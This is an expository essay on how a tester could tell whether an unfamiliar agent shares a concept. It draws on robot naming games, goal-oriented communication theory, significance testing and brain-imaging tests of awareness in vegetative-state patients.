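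The speaker sends its word for this category, say "lu", or makes one up if it has none. The hearer looks up "lu" in its own vocabulary. If it finds "lower", it discards every object whose vertical position is above 0.5, which leaves the triangle. The robots have no arms, so the hearer points to the triangle by turning its camera towards it. The game succeeds if this is the object the speaker picked.

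If the hearer doesn't know the word or chooses the wrong object, the speaker points to the triangle. The speaker then slightly lowers its score for the word, while the hearer looks for a category that would have singled out the triangle and stores "lu" with that meaning. Every agent keeps a score for each pairing of a word with a meaning, and prefers the pairings that have worked best. Once a word is slightly ahead of its rivals, the agents use it more, so it succeeds more often and gets further ahead. In a population of 20 agents, "xu" was for a time the most popular word for one meaning, before "fepi" overtook it. Over many games, the success rate climbs to almost 100%.

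### What a successful guess leaves open

A successful game shows that the hearer found the object the speaker had in mind, but the two agents may still mean different things by the word. The triangle is in the lower left of the scene, so when the speaker first pointed to it, the hearer could just as well have stored "lu" as "left". The next time the speaker used "lu" for that triangle, the hearer would look for something on the left, find the triangle and succeed. Steels points out that if everything low on the board were also on the left, and vice versa, the agents would never discover the difference.

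A different scene can expose this mismatch. In a later game, the board shows four objects, and the speaker uses "lu" for a triangle that is alone in the lower half. Several objects are on the left, so a hearer that takes "lu" to mean "left" can't tell which one to choose. The speaker points to the triangle, and the hearer stores "lower" as a second meaning, which then competes with "left". If the hearer had often been the speaker and used "lu" in scenes where only "left" fitted, both agents might have ended up with "left" instead.

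Failures are hard to interpret as well. Because the cameras are a metre apart, an object near the middle of the board can be in the left half of one image and the right half of the other. Two agents with the same category and the same word for it will then choose different objects. A tester who counted this as a failure would wrongly conclude that an agent lacked the concept.

Steels also made agreement much easier than it would be with a stranger. His agents all measure the same properties, always cooperate, and understand pointing. Even so, *Conceptual Alignment*, by Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, reports that artificial agents that start without any common knowledge need thousands of interactions to agree on their symbols, whereas people often settle on a new signal at the first attempt.

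Stolk and colleagues describe a computer game in which two people can communicate only by moving shapes around a small grid. One player sees where both shapes should end up and has five seconds to move their own shape to show the partner where to go and which way to turn. Some players pause on the partner's target square and then wiggle once for each quarter-turn the partner should make. Others pause there and then leave in the direction the partner's triangle should point. The same movement can mean different things to different pairs, and even to the same pair in different rounds.

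Stolk and colleagues conclude that people share concepts rather than signals. One of their reasons is that pairs with the same task and background arrive at different signals, which they wouldn't do if communication were a matter of finding an efficient code. This doesn't quite follow, because small accidents early on can also lead Steels's agents to develop different vocabularies from the same starting point. How quickly players understand a new signal is better evidence. A player who understands a wiggle the first time must already have had the idea of a quarter-turn, and must have guessed that the partner would want to convey one. If the agent behind the wall picked up the tone for "same" after one or two corrections, that would suggest it already had the concept. If it needed thousands, it might have learned the concept along the way, or only learned what to do when it hears the tone.

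### Whether signals carry information and whether they have any effect

Steels programmed his agents to look up words and act on them, so he knew that they were using the words. In other experiments, researchers give neural networks a channel for sending symbols to each other and let them learn to use it by trial and error. The researchers then have to find out whether the networks are communicating at all. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two checks. Positive signalling means that the sender's messages depend statistically on what it perceives or does. Positive listening means that the messages change what the receiver does.

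A tester can run the first check just by keeping records. Suppose the sender sees a red cube 100 times and a blue cube 100 times, and sends symbol 1 for 90 of the red cubes but only 10 of the blue ones. Its messages then carry information about colour. The second check requires the tester to interfere. The tester replaces the message with a different one or a blank, keeps everything else the receiver perceives the same, and sees whether the receiver's choices change. If the receiver moves the left-hand object 70% of the time whichever symbol it gets, it isn't using the messages to choose.

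Lowe and colleagues trained networks on simple two-player games in which each player chooses an action and the payoff depends on both choices. In some cases, an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other player. This can happen when a network uses the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, because the two then tend to be correlated even if nobody reads the message.

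Conversely, a receiver may react to symbols that the sender emits at random. A tester at the wall would therefore need to run both checks in both directions. But signals can pass both checks and still mean different things to the two sides. If the speaker uses "lu" for "lower" and the hearer takes it to mean "left", the word still depends on what the speaker sees and changes what the hearer does. To judge whether such an exchange works, we have to say what it is supposed to achieve.

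### A user, a server and a referee

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which engineers have relied on since the 1940s, deals with noise on the line and assumes that both ends use the same code. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), the computer scientists Goldreich, Juba and Sudan examine what two parties can achieve if they have not agreed on a code. Like Wittgenstein, they tie the meaning of an exchange to its purpose. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "slab!" and an assistant brings a slab.

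The theory has three parties:

- The *user* wants to achieve something.
- The *server* may be able to help, but the user doesn't know which signals it responds to.
- The *environment* is everything else, including the things that the two of them act on.

In each round, every party receives messages, updates its internal state and sends new messages. An action counts as a message to the environment. A strategy is a rule that determines what a party does next, given its state and the messages it has received.

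Goldreich and colleagues then add a *referee*, a mathematical device that determines from the states of the environment alone whether the user has reached the goal. The theory needs one because the same string of symbols can mean different things to different servers, so the conversation alone cannot define success. The user cannot query the referee. A goal consists of a referee and a description of how the environment may behave.

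At the wall, the tester is the user, the agent is the server, and the shelf and objects are part of the environment. In a matching task, the referee would count the goal as reached once the matching object had moved forward. It would ignore the tone, so the ruling would be the same even if the agent interpreted the tone differently from the tester.

The two main kinds of goal are one-shot and multi-session. A one-shot goal must be reached by the end of the user's only session. In a multi-session goal, similar tasks keep coming without end, and the referee accepts the result as long as only a finite number of them fail. For example, a printer could spoil its first 50 pages and still meet this standard if it printed every later page perfectly.

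A server is *helpful* if at least one user strategy reaches the goal with it, even if that strategy is someone else's and our user doesn't know it. For multi-session goals, the strategy must also work from any starting state, because our user may have sent many meaningless messages before finding the right approach. An agent that understood our signals perfectly but stopped responding permanently after one mistake would not count as helpful.

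### When sensing is safe and when it is viable

Since the user cannot consult the referee, it needs its own way to tell whether the interaction is going well. Goldreich and colleagues call this *sensing*. A sensing function takes what the user can observe and returns 1 for a good sign or 0 for a bad one. The function can err in two ways, so the theory sets two conditions on it.

Sensing is *safe* if it detects failure. For a one-shot goal, this means that the sensing function almost never returns 1 at the end of a session in which the user has failed. For a multi-session goal, it means that the function returns 0 infinitely often whenever the referee rules the whole run a failure. A late warning is acceptable for a multi-session goal because the user still has time to change its approach.

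Sensing is *viable* with a particular server if some user strategy gets good signs when it works with that server. For a one-shot goal, the strategy must almost always end with a 1 (a good sign). For a multi-session goal, it may get only a finite number of 0s (bad signs).

Viability and safety are each trivial to meet alone. Juba notes in *Compatibility among Diversity* that a sensor that is always positive is viable but unsafe, and one that is always negative is safe but not viable. Together, the two conditions guarantee success, because viability means that a suitable strategy gets only finitely many 0s (negative readings), while safety means that a failed run would produce infinitely many.

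Sensing does not have to detect every success. Juba imagines a user who controls a warehouse robot over a network and wants it to deliver a package. If something blocks the view of the delivery point, the user may not see that the package has arrived. This is acceptable as long as the user can get confirmation, for example by clearing the view or having another robot report the delivery. But the sensor must not return 1 while the package is still on its shelf.

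The user can also get feedback by checking the server's answers, even those it could not have worked out itself. Suppose the tester asks whether a very large number is prime, and the agent signals that it isn't. The tester may be unable to check this directly, but can ask for two factors and multiply them. A wrong answer would be easy to catch, whatever the agent's motives. Juba describes a more general version in which a computer with little memory hands a long calculation to a much larger machine. The smaller computer asks for the full record of the calculation and checks randomly chosen steps. A false record must contain at least one bad step, and enough random checks will probably find it.

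### Trying one interpretation after another

With sensing in place, Goldreich and colleagues can construct a *universal strategy*, which reaches the goal with every server in some class although the user doesn't know which of them it has met. The user needs a list of all the strategies it might try. Each one amounts to an interpretation of what the server's signals mean and what it responds to. For a multi-session goal, the user then does the following:

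1. It acts on the first strategy in the list as though it were the right one.
2. For a set number of rounds it ignores bad signs, to give the server time to recover from whatever the previous strategy did to it.
3. After this grace period, it keeps going for as long as sensing returns 1.
4. When sensing returns 0, it drops the strategy and starts again with the next one in the list.

The proof that this works has two parts. First, the user cannot get stuck with a bad strategy, because safety guarantees that if the strategy keeps failing, sensing will give a 0 after the grace period and the user will move on. Second, if sensing is viable with this server, the list contains a strategy that gets only 1s after the grace period, and the user will keep that strategy if it gets there. If that strategy is number 500, the user drops at most 499 others first. The user might also stop earlier, at a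 strategy that nobody designed for this server but that sensing never rejects. By safety, that strategy also reaches the goal.

In practice, sensing may wrongly reject even a good strategy. The user can allow for this by going through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which gives every strategy infinitely many chances. If the chance of wrongly rejecting the good strategy is one in three, the chance of doing so five times in a row is about 0.4%.

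For every server in the class, the theorem requires a strategy whose sensing is viable with that server and safe with all the others. This is slightly more than is suggested by the summary sometimes given, that if a server can help anyone, it can help us. If the user gets feedback from the environment after each round on whether it has succeeded, the sensing requirement is met automatically, and the server only has to be helpful. Otherwise someone has to design the sensing, which may be the hard part.

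Under the universal strategy, a user acts on a guess about what the server's messages mean before understanding the server, and changes the guess when something goes wrong. The order of the list of interpretations affects only how long this takes. A user with a good idea of what the server speaks can put that interpretation first, and will lose no time if it is right.

### Two printers that need opposite signals

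An example from Goldreich and colleagues shows why sensing matters. The environment gives the user a series of binary digits to print. One printer prints each digit it receives, and the other prints the opposite digit.

| Digit to print | User's strategy | Digit sent | Plain printer | Reversing printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send it unchanged | 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | Send it unchanged | 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
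| 0 | Reverse it first | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| 1 | Reverse it first | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |

Both printers are helpful, because each works perfectly with one of the two strategies. But if the user never sees the output, no single strategy works with both, because exactly one printer would get each digit right, whatever the user sends. Over an endless series of digits, at least one printer must make infinitely many mistakes.

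Suppose the environment also sends the user feedback on whether the last digit was printed correctly. The user can start by sending digits unchanged and switch to reversing them if the feedback shows an error. This works with both printers, though a few digits may come out wrong at the start. Goldreich and colleagues mention a more realistic version in which one printer takes PostScript files and the other takes PDFs.

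An agent behind the wall might work like the reversing printer and sound the tone when two objects are different. A tester who insisted on the original interpretation would mark every answer wrong, even though the agent was perfectly distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones. The tester should be free to change the interpretation, but with enough interpretations available, one will fit the past answers by luck. The universal strategy keeps checking its current interpretation against new results, and a tester should do the same with new pairs.

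### Why the search can take exponentially long

With two printers, the search ends almost immediately. Goldreich and colleagues used servers with passwords to prove that in general it can be impractically slow. Such a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with its secret string of digits. It is still helpful, because a user who knows the string can put it at the start of each message and succeed as before.

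A user who doesn't know the string has to guess. A password of *n* binary digits can take *N* = 2 × 2 × … × 2 (*n* times) different values. Each message tries only one of them, and silence tells the user only that this one was wrong. If every password is equally likely, the chance of having found the right one after *m* messages is at most *m*/*N*. After *N*/2 messages it is still no more than one half, so the user must expect at least *N*/4 failures. (This is for goals where every round without help counts as a failure. If the referee can delay its verdicts, the guaranteed number of failures drops to about the square root of *N*/8, which still grows exponentially with *n*.)

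| Length of password in binary digits | Possible passwords | Time to try them all at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

The proof covers every strategy the user could follow, so no cleverer method would help. A stranger could easily have a greeting that serves as a password, because it doesn't recognise a message without it. The tester would have no way of knowing how close the last attempt had been. Even after a million failed attempts, the tester could therefore not rule out that a silent agent has the concept and is willing to help.

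To do better, the user must know something about the server. Juba describes an analysis he did with Sudan of servers designed to work well with a certain population of users. If the user chooses its strategies at random from a similar population, its performance will be within a fairly large constant factor of a typical member's. This is presumably why people communicate so well with one another, since each of us has spent a lifetime dealing with similar people.

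The other way is to restrict the search to simple strategies. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, considered goals in which every session lasts a single round and sensing gives reliable feedback immediately. They showed that finding a strategy is then equivalent to on-line learning, a standard machine learning problem in which a program receives an example, makes a prediction, is told whether it was right, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. The incoming message is the example, the outgoing message is the prediction, and sensing provides the feedback. A suitable learning program that makes at most *m* mistakes gives a user that fails in at most *m* + 1 sessions.

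The user can make far fewer mistakes when each one rules out many interpretations. Suppose the user has about a million interpretations, each recommending "yes" or "no" in every round, and follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining interpretations drop out, so 20 mistakes are enough to find the right one. With a password, each mistake rules out only one possibility. Following the majority of a million interpretations still takes a lot of computing, but Juba and Vempala give an efficient method for a useful class of strategies that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They also found that a plain yes or no seems to be adequate feedback only in very simple settings. In richer settings, the user would need to learn more from each mistake, as Steels's hearer does when the speaker points to the right object.

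### Where sensing is necessary

For one-shot goals, the user needs sensing. Juba states that some strategy works with every server in a class if and only if some sensing function is safe for the whole class and viable with each server in it. Given such a function, the universal strategy works with every server. Conversely, given a strategy that works with every server, we can treat its stopping as the good sign. This sign is safe because the strategy almost never stops without reaching the goal, and viable because it eventually stops with every server in the class.

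If sensing is safe with all helpful servers, it is also safe with all servers, including useless and hostile ones. If some useless server could fool the user into seeing success, it would do so in a finite exchange, where the user's messages have some maximum length, say 100 digits. Another server could behave exactly like the useless one for messages of up to 100 digits, but help anyone who sends longer ones in the right format. This second server is helpful, because a user who sends long messages can reach the goal with it. But it would fool our user just as the useless one did, which contradicts the assumption that sensing is safe with all helpful servers.

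We therefore cannot make testing easier by assuming that the agent means well. If we know only that it could help somebody, our checks have to be good enough to catch a deceiver. We can relax them only if we know something more specific about the agent.

For multi-session goals, sensing is enough, but nobody has proved it necessary in any useful sense. Goldreich and colleagues give an example where the user succeeds with no feedback at all. In each session the server has to deliver a certain message to the environment at least once, and wrong messages do no harm. The user tries the first strategy in the first session, the first two in the second, the first three in the third and so on. If the 500th strategy is the right one, the user succeeds in every session from the 500th onwards but never finds out which strategy worked.

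Formally, even this user has a safe sensing function, because a function that always returns 1 is safe for a user that eventually always succeeds, but such a function provides no information. Juba and Vempala accordingly describe feedback as essential for reliable success in a single session and "not known to be essential" over many sessions. A tester who has to stop at some point and report a result is in the single-session position, and so needs informative sensing.

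### Reaching the goal without sharing a concept

The proofs don't require the user to find out what the server means. The user stops searching at the first interpretation that sensing never rejects, and that interpretation only has to be good enough for the goal. On a board where low objects were always on the left, a hearer that took "lu" to mean "left" could keep that meaning forever. Juba writes that the theory in a sense side-steps meaning, partly because the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that different translations can fit everything a speaker says and does.

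Reaching the goal therefore shows that misunderstanding no longer gets in the way of that goal, but not that the two sides share a concept. The theory also allows either side to work out how to reach the goal. A crane with a joystick is a helpful server for moving the matching cube forward, because an operator who knows which cube matches can use the crane to move it. A tester could become the operator without noticing. Suppose the agent moves whichever object the tester put down last, and the tester gradually falls into the habit of putting down the matching object last. The right object will then move forward every time, but only the tester will have the concept "same".

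A different kind of goal would avoid this. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish goals where the user must get the server to do something from goals where the user needs information that only the server can observe, as when a user consults a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. At the wall, a helper could put pairs of objects where only the agent can see them. The tester would have to report from the agent's signals alone whether the objects in each pair were the same, and the helper would then reveal them. The tester couldn't steer the agent towards the right answer because the tester wouldn't know it.

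If the tester is right about many new pairs, something on the agent's side of the wall must have compared the objects. It could be a circuit that subtracts one image from another, or an agent that treats two objects as the same if their colours match and has never met a pair that match in colour but not in shape. The same difficulty arises in certifying that two AI agents use a term alike, because they may complete every task together and still disagree about a case that no task has included.

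## Calculating the odds of a lucky match and of a missed concept

If the agent behind the wall sounded its tone at random, a tester who relied on it would still judge about half of the hidden pairs correctly. A lucky enough run would look just like the answers of an agent that has the concept "same". The tester can't rule this out completely, but can calculate how often luck would produce a given score, and how often an agent that has the concept would fall short of the pass mark.

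### What a guessing agent would score

Suppose the tester runs 20 trials of the matching task with two objects to choose from, and the agent moves the right one 15 times. The chance level, or the expected success rate of an agent that guesses, is one half. Twenty right or wrong answers can form 2^20, or 1,048,576, sequences, and guessing makes them all equally likely. Of these, 21,700 contain 15 or more right answers, so a guessing agent scores 15 or more with probability 21,700/1,048,576, or about 0.021. Statisticians call this probability of doing at least as well by chance alone the *p*-value of the result.

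The same method, known as the binomial test, works for any number of options. With *n* trials and a chance level of *c*, the probability of exactly *k* right answers is

C(*n*, *k*) × *c*ᵏ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials are the right ones. Adding up this probability for the observed score and every higher score gives the *p*-value. With four objects and 10 trials, *c* is one quarter, and a guessing agent gets 7 or more right with probability 0.0035. That is about a sixth of the probability in the first test, from half as many trials, because each lucky guess is rarer.

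The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that being right on one doesn't change the odds on the next. If the tester leaves the matching object on the left for ten trials and the agent always moves the left-hand object, the agent gets ten answers right with what amounts to one guess. The tester can prevent this by tossing a coin before each trial to decide where the matching object goes. An agent with no information then has an even chance of being right on each trial, whatever its habits.

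### How repeated tries make luck more likely

If 100 guessing agents take the 20-trial test, about two will score 15 or more, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 88%. A tester who examines 100 agents and reports only the best one will therefore usually report a score of 15 or more, even if none of them has the concept.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false pass among 100 agents below 5%, the tester would require a *p*-value below 0.0005 from each, which means at least 18 correct answers out of 20. An agent that is right 80% of the time would meet this standard only about one time in five. Giving the agents that pass a second test with new objects is often better. A guessing agent passes both tests with probability 0.0004, so the risk for the whole group falls to about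 4%.

A tester can create the same problem with a single agent by deciding when to stop. Suppose the tester plans to stop after 20 trials if the agent has at least 15 right, and otherwise to run 10 more and accept at least 21 out of 30. A guessing agent has about a 2.1% chance of reaching each score, but a 3.3% chance of reaching at least one of them. If the tester checks the score after every trial and sets no limit on the number of trials, a guessing agent will eventually reach any *p*-value, however small. Streaks can also mislead. A guessing agent has a 3% chance of getting five particular trials in a row right if the tester names them in advance, but a 25% chance of getting five in a row somewhere in 20 trials. The tester should therefore fix the number of trials beforehand or calculate the probability for the stopping rule used.

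A false pass also becomes more likely if the tester is free to reinterpret the agent's signals. A tester who allows for an agent that works like the reversing printer, and so accepts either 15 right or 15 wrong, doubles the probability of a false pass to 4.1%. If the tester is also willing to read the tone as "same colour", "same shape" or "same size", each with its reverse, there are eight readings in all, and the probability can be as high as 17%. With a million unrelated readings, there is a better than even chance that at least one fits all 20 answers. The tester can still use the first 20 trials to find the best reading, but must then keep it unchanged for a new set of trials and count only those.

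### When a surprising score is weak evidence

The *p*-value of 0.021 was calculated by assuming that the agent was guessing, so it does not mean there is a 2.1% probability that the agent was guessing. It also contains no information about how an agent with the concept would have done. If such an agent would hardly ever get five wrong, the result is surprising on either hypothesis.

The likelihood ratio compares the two. It is the probability of the result if the agent has the concept, divided by the probability of the same result if the agent is guessing. For 15 right and 5 wrong, when agents with the concept are right 90% of the time, the ratio is

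(0.9¹⁵ × 0.1⁵) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 2.2

The number of possible orders of the answers appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If agents with the concept are right only 80% of the time, the ratio rises to about 11.8, because five mistakes is then close to the expected number.

To turn this ratio into a probability that the agent has the concept, the tester needs a starting estimate, or prior. The calculation is easiest in odds. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 11.8 gives odds of 11.8 to 9, or a probability of 57%.

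| How often agents with the concept are right | Likelihood ratio for 15 of 20 | Probability of the concept if the prior is 10% | Probability of the concept if the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13.7 | 60% | 93% |
| 80% | 11.8 | 57% | 92% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 19% | 68% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 2% | 13% |

The first row is the most favourable case, since no other success rate makes 15 out of 20 more likely. In the last row, the score is evidence *against* the concept, even though the agent has passed at the usual 5% level. If agents that have the concept are right 95% of the time, they make about one mistake in 20 trials, and a guesser is more likely than they are to make five.

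The tester could estimate the success rate by giving the same trials to people who certainly have the concept, although an unfamiliar agent might find them harder or easier. A tester who thinks success rates of 80% and 90% are equally likely can use the average of the two ratios, which is 7. The prior is more a matter of judgment. Minsky's reasons for expecting problem-solvers to share simple ideas would justify a higher prior for "same" than for "overpriced", but not a specific number. New trials make the prior less important. A second set of 20 with the same score would multiply the odds by 11.8 again, for a total of about 139, and raise a prior of 10% to 94%.

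The ratio only compares having the concept with guessing. A trained routine that was right 80% of the time would be just as likely to produce this score as a subject that had the concept, and more trials of the same kind would never distinguish the two.

### Taking chance out of a score

A raw score of 75% means one thing when there are two options and another when there are four. To make such scores comparable, testers often use

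(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for an agent at chance level and 1 for a perfect one. Fifteen out of 20 with two options gives (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, and 7 out of 10 with four options gives (0.7 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.6. A score of 0.5 is what we would expect from an agent that knows the answer in half of the trials and guesses in the rest.

This corrects the size of the score but doesn't show how reliable it is. Three right out of four also gives 0.5, although a guessing agent does at least that well 31% of the time. A tester should also report the number of trials, or a lower limit that accounts for it, such as the Wilson bound.

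### Failing a test despite having the concept

An agent that has the concept "same" and is right 80% of the time will score below 15 out of 20 about one time in five. The probability that such an agent passes is the test's power, here about 80%. An agent that is right 90% of the time fails only about 1% of the time, but one that is right 70% of the time fails more often than it passes. Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but causes more missed concepts. Reducing both requires more trials or better ones. With 40 trials and a pass mark of 27, guessing agents pass 1.9% of the time, and agents that are right 80% of the time fail 1.9% of the time.

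These figures assume that the agent is trying to answer and is able to. It may be unable to act, for example because the objects are too heavy for it to move. It may have no motive, because nothing in the task matters to it or because it lost interest partway through. Or it may have misunderstood the instruction and moved the object that differs from the sample. This misunderstanding should be detectable, since five or fewer right answers out of 20 are as unlikely by luck as 15 or more.

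Such failures can make a negative result almost uninformative. In the 20-trial test, guessing agents fail 98% of the time and agents that are right 80% of the time fail 20% of the time, so a failure lowers the odds that an agent has the concept, rather than is guessing, by a factor of five. If half of the agents with the concept cannot move the objects and so do no better than chance, 59% of agents with the concept fail, and a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.7. The tester can check for this problem with a task that makes the same demands but doesn't involve "same", such as moving whichever object has a light on it. If an agent fails this task too, the tester can't infer anything about the concept from its failure in the original test.

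### Imagined tennis as an answer

Doctors face the same problem with people who have survived severe brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness, but show no sign of awareness. An examiner looks for awareness by giving commands such as "squeeze my hand". A patient who understands the command but cannot move will fail this test.

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues tried a test that required no movement. They asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking around her house. They recorded her brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The tennis request produced activity in an area involved in imagining coordinated movements, and the house request produced activity in an area involved in finding one's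 way. Her responses were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic reactions to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, until she was cued to rest. At a critic's suggestion, they also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity using the same analysis.

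The timing is good evidence, but the volunteer's result adds little. Even if such sentences had this effect on half of all people, one volunteer would have had an even chance of not showing it, and an injured brain might react differently. Two of the critics, Nachev and Husain, had set a much higher standard, requiring researchers to show that the activity cannot occur without the behaviour. Owen and colleagues objected that this would take an infinite number of experiments. For a likelihood ratio, researchers would need to know only how often the activity occurs in people who are not following the instruction, but one volunteer is far too few to estimate this.

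In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues used the two imagined actions as signals for answering questions. Of the 54 patients they tested, five could change their brain activity on instruction. They asked one of these patients six questions about his family, and told him to imagine tennis for one reply and moving around a familiar place for the other. He answered five correctly, and the scan showed no usable response to the last. If each answer had been a coin toss, he would have got at least five of the six right 11% of the time. But a brain that was not following the instructions would usually have produced neither pattern of activity, so luck is a less likely explanation than this figure suggests.

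Answering this way is also harder than following a command. The patient has to remember which image stands for which reply, think about the question, and hold the right image long enough for it to show on the scan. A patient could know his father's name and still fail at any of these steps.

### Three patients and a disputed calculation

fMRI scanners are expensive, and not every patient can go into one. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported a cheaper test in *The Lancet* using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They told 16 patients in a vegetative state to imagine moving either their right hand or their toes each time they heard a tone. The instruction stayed the same for a block of 15 tones and then changed. The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish "hand" trials from "toe" trials on most of the blocks, then tested it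 on the rest. For three of the 16 patients, the program was accurate enough that Cruse and colleagues concluded the patients were following the commands.

In January 2013 the same journal published *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, a critique by Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who had obtained the data and software from Cruse's group. They argued that Cruse's group had miscalculated the odds of a lucky match, though they did not object to the program itself. They also argued that nothing else supported the result, because nobody could independently check whether these patients were doing the task.

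The program had 30,000 measurements for each trial but at most about 200 trials per patient, so it was bound to find meaningless patterns. The researchers meant to expose these by testing it on blocks it had not seen, but they always left out a hand block together with its neighbouring toe block. If a patient's muscle tension or wakefulness drifted slowly during the session, neighbouring blocks could share accidental features that distant ones did not. Goldfine and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every possible pairing. For two of the three patients, the program did worse the further apart the two blocks were, falling to chance level for one and below it for the other.

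The second mistake was to use the binomial test, which assumes that trials are independent. In the patients' recordings, trials within a block resembled one another. *Webappendix for Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* explains the effect with coins. If we flip 100 pennies, we get fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads only 3.5% of the time. If we instead flip a ten-cent piece 10 times and count each flip as ten pennies, we get fewer than 40% or more than 60% heads 34% of the time.

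If this was happening in the EEG data, the program should have done remarkably badly about as often as it did remarkably well. Goldfine and colleagues applied it separately to many moments before and after the tone, and found too many results at both extremes. Even in the original analysis, the program was right for only 39% and 41% of trials in two patients. Scores that low are unlikely to arise by chance under the binomial test (*p* of about 0.03 in each case). Following the instructions should make the two kinds of trial easier to tell apart, so it is hard to see how it could produce such low scores.

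Goldfine and colleagues replaced the binomial test with a permutation test. They swapped the labels "hand" and "toe" among whole blocks, reran the analysis for each new arrangement, and counted how many arrangements gave a score as high as the real one. Because the trials in each block stay together, it doesn't matter that they resemble one another.

| Patient | Trials | Accuracy on neighbouring blocks | Accuracy on all pairs of blocks | *p*-value from binomial test | *p*-value from permutation test |
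|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 61% | 56% | 0.0015 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 146 | 71% | 59% | 0.0000003 | 0.065 |
| 13 | 96 | 78% | 80% | 0.00000003 | 0.029 |

Of the 16 patients tested, only Patient 13 remained below 0.05, with a *p*-value of 0.029. If none of the patients had been following the commands, the probability that at least one would get a *p*-value that low is up to 37%. Goldfine and colleagues corrected for this mainly by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of passes that are false. No patient's result remained significant after this correction, or after the Bonferroni correction, which required a *p*-value of about 0.003.

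The new test had its own weakness, which was that it couldn't produce a low *p*-value for a patient with few blocks. Patient 13 had only four blocks of each kind. Eight blocks can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the lowest *p*-value the patient could have achieved was 1/35, or 0.029, which is what the patient got. For the same reason, 11 of the 16 patients had too few blocks to pass the Bonferroni threshold however well they followed the commands. The web appendix acknowledges that the result for Patient 13 doesn't settle whether the patient was doing the task. Patients 1 and 12, by contrast, had enough blocks to reach much lower *p*-values than they did.

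Goldfine and colleagues also looked for the drop in certain rhythms that normally occurs over the brain's movement areas when a person imagines moving. They found it in all five healthy volunteers whose data they had, including two whom the original program had failed to detect, and in none of the 16 patients. This is stronger evidence against the original conclusion than the corrected *p*-values are, but an injured brain might not produce the usual drop.

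*The Lancet* printed a reply by Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2013) under the same title. By then the group had published *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2012), which used a different method. They asked a patient who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years to *try* to move each hand, with periods of rest in between. They recorded from four places on the scalp, compared with 25 electrodes in the 2011 analysis, and reported evidence that the patient was attempting the movements. Fewer measurements leave less room for accidental patterns, and comparing effort with rest lets the researchers look for a familiar physical change. But success with one patient using a new method does not validate the three original results.

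### How many patients the tests miss

The same imaging tests can also miss people who understand. In *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, nine of ten healthy people passed the tennis test, but none of the three patients who could follow commands at the bedside did. Two of the seven patients who did not follow commands passed. The study counts those two as false positives because it takes the bedside examination as the standard. If the purpose of the scan is to find patients whom the examination misses, they could equally be its only successes. The criterion was also very lenient, because at least one healthy volunteer had shown no activity in the relevant area, so any activity there was enough for a patient to pass.

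A patient may also fail one test and pass another. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* describes a patient who could follow some commands at the bedside. He showed no significant activity in the fMRI tasks, but his EEG changed as expected when he imagined a movement (*p* = 0.004). Another patient passed both the EEG and fMRI tests, although doctors had carried out 21 examinations over two years and found only a vegetative state.

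*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, compared bedside examinations of 353 patients with their results on fMRI, EEG or both. The data came from six centres in several countries and were collected between 2006 and 2023. Patients with cognitive motor dissociation respond to commands in their brain activity but not outwardly.

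| Bedside examination | Passed fMRI or EEG | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response to commands | 60 (25%) | 181 (75%) | 241 |
| Response to commands | 43 (38%) | 69 (62%) | 112 |

The bottom row contains the clearest evidence of missed concepts. These 112 patients had shown at the bedside that they could follow a command or speak intelligibly, but most of them still failed. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining something for minutes at a time takes more memory, attention and persistence than squeezing a hand once. The centres had also set their criteria to avoid false passes, which makes misses more common. Even when the centres tried out their methods on healthy people, the pass rate ranged from 70% to 100% across studies.

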